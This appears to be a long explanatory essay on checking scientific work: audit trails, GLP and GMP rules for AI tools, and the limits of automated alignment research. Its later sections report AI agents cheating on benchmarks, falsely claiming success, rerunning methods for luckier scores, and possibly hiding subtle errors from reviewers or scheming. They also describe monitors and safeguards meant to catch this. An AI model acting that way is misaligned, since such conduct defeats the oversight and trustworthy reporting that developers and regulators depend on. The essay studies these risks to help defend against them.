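A model has no financial interests, but its results can still be biased towards a conclusion. In the immigration study by Miao and colleagues, a short statement of belief was enough to shift agents' results. Readers would therefore learn more about an agent from its full instructions than from a conflict-of-interest statement. The person who wrote the instructions should still declare any financial interests.

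### False data in 526 clinical trials

Evidence from a medical journal shows how much checking the work can add. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and one of the journal's editors, had become concerned about false data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal from February 2017 to March 2020.

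Carlisle obtained individual patient data for 153 of the trials, in spreadsheets with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. For the others, Carlisle had only the manuscript, its supporting information and the authors' other papers. "False" data included impossible values, wrong calculations and duplicated figures or numbers, so the term covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data seemed serious enough that a journal would have retracted it.

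| | Trials | With false data | Zombie trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient data supplied | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The comparison was not randomised. For the first two years, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious, such as incredible results or an author's history of false data. From early 2019, the journal asked for them routinely, but only for manuscripts from the seven countries that submitted the most.

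Suspicion explains little of the difference. Carlisle found false data in 50% of the trials with spreadsheets in the earlier period (8 of 16), and still found it in 43% (59 of 137) after most requests became routine.

The choice of countries doesn't explain it either. Among trials from mainland China, Carlisle found false data in none of the 39 earlier trials without spreadsheets, but in 22 of the 48 later trials with them. For South Korea, the figures were 1 of 59 and 5 of 20. Researchers in both countries are unlikely to have become so much less reliable so quickly. It is more likely that Carlisle missed false data in the earlier trials.

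A more serious weakness is that one person made all the judgements and knew where each trial came from. Carlisle acknowledges that this may have magnified any personal bias, and that the zombie label is an opinion. Carlisle sometimes found more false data on a second or third look at a spreadsheet, and so must have missed some. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate for clinical trials in general, but the advantage of having the spreadsheets is too large to dismiss.

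Spreadsheets help because they contain many more numbers than papers do. A typical paper reported averages and spreads for about five patient characteristics before treatment, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, plotted columns to find recurring sequences, counted final digits and recalculated the reported statistics. Sorting one spreadsheet of 536 rows by age, height and weight revealed several copied blocks of data. The journal had already published that paper after Carlisle edited it through five revisions.

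A statistical test of the summary figures alone would have missed most of the problems, because in 61 of the 73 trials with false data, the patients' average characteristics did not differ suspiciously between treatment groups. Information about a trial's authors is not much help either. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024), a later study of submissions to the same journal, found that problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to tell from the rest. Finding them often depended on individual patient data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes a nine-month period from June 2023 in which an editor at the journal requested both the patient data and the statistical code for every trial sent to reviewers.

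Checks on people still played a part in Carlisle's work. In one trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Carlisle could not have learned who did it from the spreadsheet. Sanctions were less useful, because the journal had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to investigate. Journals, including *Anaesthesia*, later published 24 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data, and 15 of those were zombies.

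Some of these methods would work less well on data that an agent invented. People who make up thousands of numbers tend to copy blocks or repeat patterns, but an agent can write a short program that draws realistic values at random. Recalculating results should work at least as well for agents as for people, since agents' unsupported numbers are mostly real values from the wrong run. If an agent reports its best run as the average of five, anyone with all five results can quickly find the error.

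### Audit trails for agents

Individual data are useful only if they are genuine and complete. The OECD's *Integrität von GLP-Daten* (2021), the German translation of its guidance on data integrity in safety laboratories, sums up the requirements with the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

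An audit trail automatically records who created, changed or deleted an electronic entry, what they did, when and why. It serves the same purpose as the rule on legible corrections for paper entries.

It is easy to record what an agent did and when, but recording who did it is more complicated. The product's name is not enough, because two runs under that name may have used different versions or instructions. A useful entry would identify the exact model version, its settings and instructions, the tools it could use and the person who started the run. The recorded reason for an action is less reliable, because an agent's explanation for excluding a rat, for example, is also generated text and may not describe what led to the exclusion.

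The surrounding program should write this record, not the agent. Nearly all submissions to *Into the Unknown* lacked adequate records, although the instructions required them, so asking agents to keep their own records is not enough. The program should also store the record where the agent cannot edit it.

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash. A regulator who had already received the latest hash would then see that it no longer matches. The chain can't correct errors in what was originally recorded, such as a weight taken from the wrong rat.

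The OECD guidance also covers metadata, the information that gives a value its context. The number 0.182 means little unless the file also identifies the run, the measure and the unit. Misattribution happens largely when a value is separated from its metadata, so a laboratory could have a program copy results from labelled files directly into the report's tables and have the agent write only the surrounding text.

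According to the same guidance, open-ended or subjective procedures increase the risk to data, and simple, well-defined workflows reduce it. That is a reason to give an agent a narrow task in a safety study, even if it could plan the whole study. The guidance also warns that validating a computer system reduces the risk but does not remove it, and that people may review data too lightly because they trust the validation.

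### Qualifying a model as an instrument

Laboratories already test balances and software before relying on them, and they could test AI models in the same way. The OECD's answers to laboratories' questions require a laboratory to validate any calculation software it uses for a Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) study, even software from an outside supplier. The laboratory must judge whether the supplier's tests are sufficient, and it must fully validate any program it modifies. The answers, last updated in August 2026, have no entry on AI. BfR's *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice* lists a December 2024 paper on IT security as the newest in the OECD's GLP series, and the series has no document on AI either.

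The most detailed proposal for AI comes from drug manufacturing, which has its own rules, called Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft that the European Commission and an international scheme for drug inspectors put out for consultation in July 2025. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A company would have to:

- describe exactly what the model is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones;
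- set pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces;
- test the model on data that nobody used to develop it, under a plan approved in advance;
- evaluate every later change to the model or the process, and justify any decision not to retest;
- monitor whether performance declines or the inputs drift away from those it tested.

The draft allows only static models, which do not learn during use, and deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. It states that large language models should not be used for critical tasks. For other tasks, a qualified person must be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

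The ban may not survive. The draft annex received about 1,300 comments, and notes by EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, record that industry groups asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses if a strong risk-based framework supports them. In *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for a workshop in June and July 2026, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate such models and whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of safeguards to be sufficient. The agency had expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. That month the inspectors' scheme also backed a new expert group on AI, according to Pütz's page *AI in the GMP environment*.

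Requiring identical outputs from an agent may be reasonable, even though a laboratory accepts a balance whose readings for the same rat vary slightly. A good balance is rarely wrong by much. An agent's average error rate doesn't limit the size of its worst error, so an agent that is usually right may occasionally report a number unrelated to the rat's weight.

One way around the problem is to have the agent write an ordinary program. People can test it and fix its code, and the laboratory can then use it without the agent. The same data will always give the same result, and existing rules for software should apply. This would work for routine calculations, but not for tasks that need fresh judgement in each study.

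Meeting the requirement to match the old process could take a lot of testing. Kelly and Boring put average human performance at one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule for random audits, a laboratory would need between 300 and 3,000 error-free tests to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate was no higher than that. If the developer released a new version every month and the laboratory adopted each one, it would need up to 36,000 tests a year. A program can mark tests with known answers, so this is feasible for copying and arithmetic, but probably not for judging whether a liver lesion matters.

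A laboratory could save effort by running both versions on the same tasks and having people examine only the answers that differ. This would reveal most new errors but not errors that both versions make. The laboratory could also adopt fewer updates. But if it rents the model over the internet, the developer may change or retire it, and an inspector may later be unable to rerun the version used in a study. A model that the laboratory can download and archive avoids this problem, even if it is somewhat less capable.

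Passing the tests qualifies a model only for the use the tests covered. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes a company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results, they found that every incident at one site was rated medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The tool had learned to look for words such as "sterile" from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The company now requires a formal assessment before it uses the tool at a new site.

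The draft annex would let a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company would then have to monitor that person's consistency. In Bhandari's example, even a consistent reviewer might have approved every rating, because the error was visible only in the pattern of ratings.

### Making a person or company answer for the agent

Penalties can still deter the people who control an agent, even if they can't deter the agent itself. Under EMA's notes, the companies that sponsor trials or apply for approval are ultimately responsible for following the rules. In GLP, the OECD makes a laboratory's management responsible for outside services too. A supplier doesn't have to belong to a GLP inspection programme, but management must confirm that the supplier has a suitable quality system. An AI developer could therefore supply the model without undergoing a GLP inspection.

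The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors took a similar approach in 2023, when it advised against listing chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors remain responsible for the whole paper and should disclose how they used AI.

These rules restore deterrence only if someone is likely to discover the errors. Suppose a thorough check costs a company $5,000 per report and prevents a serious error in one report in 100, and the company loses $1 million whenever a regulator finds such an error. If regulators find 20% of these errors, checking saves the company an average of $2,000 per report, which is less than it costs. The saving rises to $8,000, more than the cost, if regulators find 80%. A company may also check its reports because it cares about patients, but liability works much better when the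 regulator checks the work too.

The responsible person must also be able to check the work. Carlisle recalls two COVID-19 papers that relied on confidential patient data from a company called Surgisphere. Journals retracted both when it emerged that only one author had access to the data. The others were qualified, named and accountable, but they could not have checked the numbers. A scientist who signs 50 agent-written reports a day is in much the same position, even with full access to the logs, because there isn't time to check them all.

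A sensible rule would therefore require the signer to have the raw data, enough time to examine them and the authority to refuse to sign. This would limit how many reports one person could sign, which would remove some of the savings from using agents. Penalizing the laboratory may also fail to correct a fault in the model, which only the developer can fix. The laboratory could, for example, use its contract to require the developer to report known faults and give notice of changes.

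### What a repeated study or a proof can miss

The OECD guidance separates data integrity, which is whether the data are complete and trustworthy, from data quality, which includes whether they suit their purpose. Measures that protect integrity cannot guarantee quality, so a study can have a complete record and still be poorly designed.

Repeating the work can reveal more, depending on what changes between the original and the repetition.

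| What someone repeats | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same code on the same data | Reported numbers that the code does not produce | Errors in the code or data |
| New code from the written method, on the same data | Programming errors and gaps in the description | False data, or a misreading that both programmers share |
| The same experiment on new animals | Invented data and chance results | A faulty instrument or design |
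| A different experiment on the same question | Faults in the original method | Assumptions that both methods share |

Suppose a laboratory weighs treated rats on one balance and untreated rats on another that reads 10 grams too high. A drug that has no effect on weight will appear to reduce it by 10 grams. Re-running the analysis or repeating the experiment on new rats will give the same answer. Each repetition will make the false result look more certain until someone swaps the balances.

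Formal proof in a language such as Lean removes the need to trust the author, because a program checks every step. It is probably the only safeguard here that works just as well when an agent replaces a person.

A formal proof guarantees only the formal statement, which may not mean what the paper claims. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. An author who forgets this may prove a theorem about the wrong quantity. A theorem can also be true but useless because no real case satisfies its conditions.

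The same gap exists when people prove properties of software. A program might recommend 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, up to 400 milligrams, and a proof can guarantee that the recommended dose never exceeds 400. The proof is still valid if a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, but the program will recommend 220 milligrams instead of 100.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the written claim. If one agent wrote both, they may contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer could ask a person who has not seen the paper to explain the formal statement in ordinary words, then compare that explanation with the paper's claim. This takes far less time than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both the formal language and the subject.

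### Hullman's objection to automatic quality filters

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues against letting machines decide which research is good, even though they can check much of the work. It reviews 23 recent works that link machine-detectable signs to research quality, and finds that many do not clearly separate two different tasks.

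Integrity filtering means checking whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example by looking for plagiarism, invented references and results that the authors' own code cannot reproduce. Hullman thinks current AI suits this task, and says that passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient for research to be valid. Epistemic filtering means trying to judge scientific value from signs such as preregistration, or whether a result holds up in new data or under different analyses. Hullman objects more strongly to relying on these signs, because they are neither necessary nor sufficient for good research.

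Replication is an imperfect test of whether a claim is true. A real effect may often fail to replicate if the experiments are too small, and a false one may replicate every time. In machine learning, for example, a method can keep beating its rivals because test data leaked into its training data. Similarly, if 90 of 100 analyses support a claim, that does not mean the claim has a 90% chance of being true, because someone chose the analyses and they may share a flaw.

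Preregistration isn't always necessary, since researchers can account for data-dependent choices in other ways, such as adjusting for multiple tests or labelling the result as exploratory. Requiring it everywhere could discourage work that begins without a clear hypothesis. Reviewers may also ignore a preregistration when there is one. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals in which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration.

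Authors will also adapt to whatever the filter rewards. If a journal ranks papers by how many analyses support them, researchers may spend less time improving their measurements or finding a better question, which don't affect the ranking. Hullman doubts that leaving the final decision to a human solves this, since busy reviewers tend to rely too much on the system's warnings.

The objection has less force for a routine safety study. Regulators' testing guidelines settle much of the design, and the study doesn't need to be novel. A regulator can reasonably refuse a report with missing raw data without judging its scientific value. But when a study fails an integrity check, reviewers should usually ask about the problem before rejecting the work. After the authors corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors, *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials in which Carlisle had found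 false data.

Hullman wants the makers of review tools to state what each sign is supposed to reveal, what decision it should affect, when it will mislead, how reviewers may misread it and how authors may adapt. The claim-to-evidence checker would be meant to establish whether a number came from the run that the paper names, and a person would use the result to decide which numbers to trace by hand. It would mislead when a correct result had an unhelpful label. A reviewer might misread "not verified" as "false", and a developer might train agents to choose labels that pass. A regulator could not tell from any of this whether the drug is safe, so the laboratory would still need a toxicologist to judge the study.

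## Alignment research done by AI, where later results may not correct mistakes

If a rat study misses a drug's damage to the liver, doctors may still notice the damage in a clinical trial or after the drug goes on sale. Some patients are harmed, but the company can withdraw the drug and investigators can find out what the study missed. It may not always be possible to correct mistakes in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If a faulty study leads a developer to believe that a very capable system is safe, that system might be able to prevent people from correcting the mistake.

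The worry that later results may not correct mistakes in alignment research is mainly about systems more capable than today's. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule, the airline lost a tribunal case but could fix the problem, and developers regularly learn from such failures.

### Why developers want AI to do this work

The main reason for automating alignment research is speed. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025. If AI speeds up the development of new models, a few hundred people may not keep up. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI will make a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear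 letting AI build its successors.

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, argues that people do not need to work out on their own how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They could first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then have it help. This should be no harder, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align a weaker system. But the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model can be trusted with safety research, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

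Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that people's eventual role in these plans is to read the results of AI-run experiments and review AI-written reports. FDA staff had much the same role before they inspected Industrial Bio-Test.

### How an assessment could be wrong without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed warning. It describes a hypothetical series of AI agents, each of which helps people study the next, more capable one. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement of how likely the next agent is to be safe. Here "safe" means not scheming, and scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to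 assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

Their argument starts by distinguishing crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, experts can agree on whether the answer is right. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, but people can still do some of them well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

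Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so alignment researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. A developer that misjudges a proxy may deploy the system before anyone notices the mistake. Scientists have often misjudged evidence and recovered, but some had much longer to do so. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they could wait decades for better experiments and theory.

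Developers train agents partly on human judgements of their work. If the judges consistently miss some kind of error, training does nothing to discourage it and may even reward it.

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never check the file name. More capable agents might also use arguments that no reviewer can follow.

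Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models as evidence that agents already make errors on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These are not the newest models, and the developers caught the behaviour, so the figures are only weak evidence about errors that reviewers miss. The case for undetected errors relies mostly on reasoning, because such errors can't be counted until someone finds them.

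### The errors that survive review

Bayes' rule shows how review changes the mix of errors. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 800 are sound, 100 contain an obvious error and 100 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and they never reject a sound paper. The chance that an error is subtle, given that it passed review, is

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

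Review has halved the number of flawed papers, but 90% of those that remain contain subtle errors, up from 50%.

Suppose the developer trains a new agent to write papers like the approved ones, and it reproduces their mix of sound and flawed work exactly.

| | Sound | Obvious error | Subtle error | Share of errors that are subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's 1,000 papers | 800 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
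| Those that pass review | 800 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| New agent's 1,000 papers | 889 | 11 | 100 | 90% |
| Those that pass review | 889 | 1 | 90 | 99% |

The training has helped a little, lowering the share of approved papers that are wrong from 11.1% to 9.3%. But the reviewers now catch only 18% of flawed papers overall, down from 50%, although they are as skilled as before. They reject 20 of the new agent's papers. A developer who still believed that they caught half of all flawed papers would conclude that another 20 had got through, when the true number is 91.

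Training could also increase the number of undetected errors. An agent rewarded for approval gets the same reward whether it corrects an error or hides it. Suppose the first agent learns to correct half of its obvious errors and turns the other half into subtle ones. It now writes 150 papers with subtle errors, and reviewers approve 135 of them. They approved only 100 flawed papers before, yet the agent seems to have improved because rejections fell from 100 to 15.

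Human scientists also learn what referees will accept, but training can expose an agent to far more verdicts than a scientist receives in a career. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, which depends on whether reviewers reward real corrections more often than well-hidden errors.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

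Suppose that, before anyone does any research, there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming and a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. Each paper reports one test. An agent that is not scheming passes the test 90% of the time. A scheming agent passes 30% of the time if the theory is right, but 90% of the time if the theory is wrong, because the test then can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

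A scheming agent's chance of passing a single test is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so a pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. If each paper relied on a different theory with its own 10% chance of being wrong, ten passes would multiply the odds by 0.4¹⁰. If all the papers share one theory, it is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, separate theories | Chance of scheming, one shared theory |
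|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten passes, the true risk is about 1 in 41, but someone who treats the papers as independent will estimate it at about 1 in 38,000. That estimate is too low by a factor of more than 900, even if uncertainty is reported honestly in every paper.

Another 90 papers of the same kind would not help. Passing one test that relied on a different theory would lower the risk from 2.4% to about 1%. Research that reduced the doubt about the shared theory from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.25%. An agent that can write 100 papers in a day may therefore be more useful if it spends the day testing the theory behind the first ten.

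In practice, nobody would know that the chance of a wrong theory was 10%, and estimating it is itself a fuzzy task. Some shared assumptions are also hard to notice. Copies of a model have the same training, and even different models' errors are correlated, so the papers may share a misconception that none of them mentions. Developers could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chose those papers, the developers would have to trust its choice.

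### Which work can results check?

Carlsmith responds to worries like these by separating alignment research according to how people can evaluate it. In some of it, researchers try to improve a score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, because researchers can test an interpretation by making predictions and running more experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging such work. They have a much worse record with conceptual research, such as identifying future threats or judging an overall safety strategy, where they can do little more than think and argue.

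Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Once agents can do the experimental work, they could run many studies on how to supervise AI in harder areas. For instance, suppose people can mark physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third. Researchers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which would give some evidence of how well its skill carries over to the third.

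This reply shows that a lot of useful work could be fairly safe to automate, but it doesn't solve the ten-paper problem. All ten papers could be good experimental science, and the mistake would still be in how someone combined them. Carlsmith agrees that combining evidence into a risk assessment is at least partly conceptual. The physics experiment may also fail to distinguish an agent that aims to be right from one that aims to satisfy its graders, because both may do equally well on every problem the graders can mark.

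Carlsmith adds that companies will want to solve many of the same evaluation problems to automate other sciences. That seems likely, but a drug company eventually learns whether its drug works, so it can make money with imperfect methods of judging research.

John Wentworth is more pessimistic in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He predicts that a company will ask an early, fairly capable AI how to align a superintelligence and get "slop", which looks fine at first glance. The company can't safely test the answer, so it may think it has solved the problem when it hasn't. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because an argument that convinces a particular group of researchers is easier to find than a real solution.

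Joshua Clymer replies that human graders can train an agent without knowing the right answers, as long as they can recognise when it is taking sensible steps to improve its beliefs. They can use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The developer could then test the agent on discoveries left out of its training data. For example, an agent that knew nothing of alignment research after 2020 could try to reach the main findings of the next five years.

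This is a good test because the answers already exist, so graders are harder to persuade of a wrong one. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on completed research that is newer than their training data. But such tests cover only questions that people have settled. Graders may also mistake reasoning that only looks careful for careful reasoning, and training would then favour convincing steps just as it can favour convincing conclusions.

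Clymer accepts that the method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned at the start or become so as the work gets harder. Clymer argues that if they remain about as earnest as human researchers, the situation is no worse than if people did the research. That may be true when comparing one agent with one person, but it is less clear for 10,000 copies of a model, which may all share a misconception that only some human researchers would have.

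### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic show what agents can do when a score is available. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

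In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though they had used neither to develop it. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement.

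The agents also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheats they detected. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat".

The second experiment covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. Their score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

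(new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it did not improve.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that generates new situations. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because each human idea was a single attempt after up to eight hours of work, while the agents' result was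 the best of about 150 attempts.

This is strong evidence that agents can reduce failures that researchers already know how to measure, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures, because some of the held-out tests were quite similar to the ones the agents used. The held-out test for power seeking, for example, used new games from the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both the auditor and the judge in Petri, so it might miss the same problems as the Claude agents whose methods it was testing.

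The study also contains a small example of the difficulty of combining evidence, in which the results for ten methods together show a decline that no single check detected. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. The web version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each method passed because the check could not detect drops below about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no real effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

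Another part of the study is closer to the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in situations the audit leaves out.

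Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They chose measurable failures partly because of the warning by Bowkis and colleagues. The two papers are therefore compatible and disagree only over how much of alignment research can be turned into problems with trustworthy scores. In Chen and colleagues' study, people still chose the failures and the benchmarks. If agents start to design the benchmarks too, a flaw in one could mislead every later study that uses it.

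### Safeguards that reach these errors

Chen's team used safeguards that resemble those of GLP. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. Any change to the code required new approval, and the operating system kept the held-out data out of the agents' reach.

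A later check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a method that the team reported. These safeguards work well against changed plans, leaked data and descriptions that don't match the code. But the agents and the code checker were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

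Inspecting complete records should also help, but they are very long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 records of machine-learning research by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to test monitors that look for cheating. The median record had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which involved cheating. An inspector who read 50 of those commands at random would have a 19% chance of seeing the one that involved cheating.

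Even a perfect inspection of the records would not show whether an honesty test measures honesty. GLP leaves that kind of question to testing guidelines and the regulator. Drug regulators also rely on proxies, and poor ones. About 90% of drugs tested on animals fail in human trials, according to Transformer. Regulators can tolerate this because those trials start with a few closely watched volunteers. A developer can likewise release a model with limited powers to a few users, which should reveal many problems. But it may not reveal how the model would behave with much more power, which is the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

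An overall safety assessment could at least list the assumptions behind each study and recalculate the risk with each assumption removed. In the ten-paper example, removing the shared theory would raise the estimated risk from 2.4% back to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a method from engineering safety cases that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Both approaches are limited to assumptions that someone has noticed.

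They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how often reviewers detect each kind of error. It would not cover errors that the first team and its agent couldn't think of.

The GLP rule that keeps the quality unit out of the study seems the most useful one against the selection effect. A developer could similarly keep some reviewers out of training by never using their verdicts to reward or select an agent. If these reviewers could catch half of the subtle errors in the earlier example, they would find 45 of the 90 that the ordinary reviewers had approved. If the developer then trained the next agent on their verdicts, they would probably catch a smaller share of that agent's errors, and the developer would need new reviewers who notice different things.
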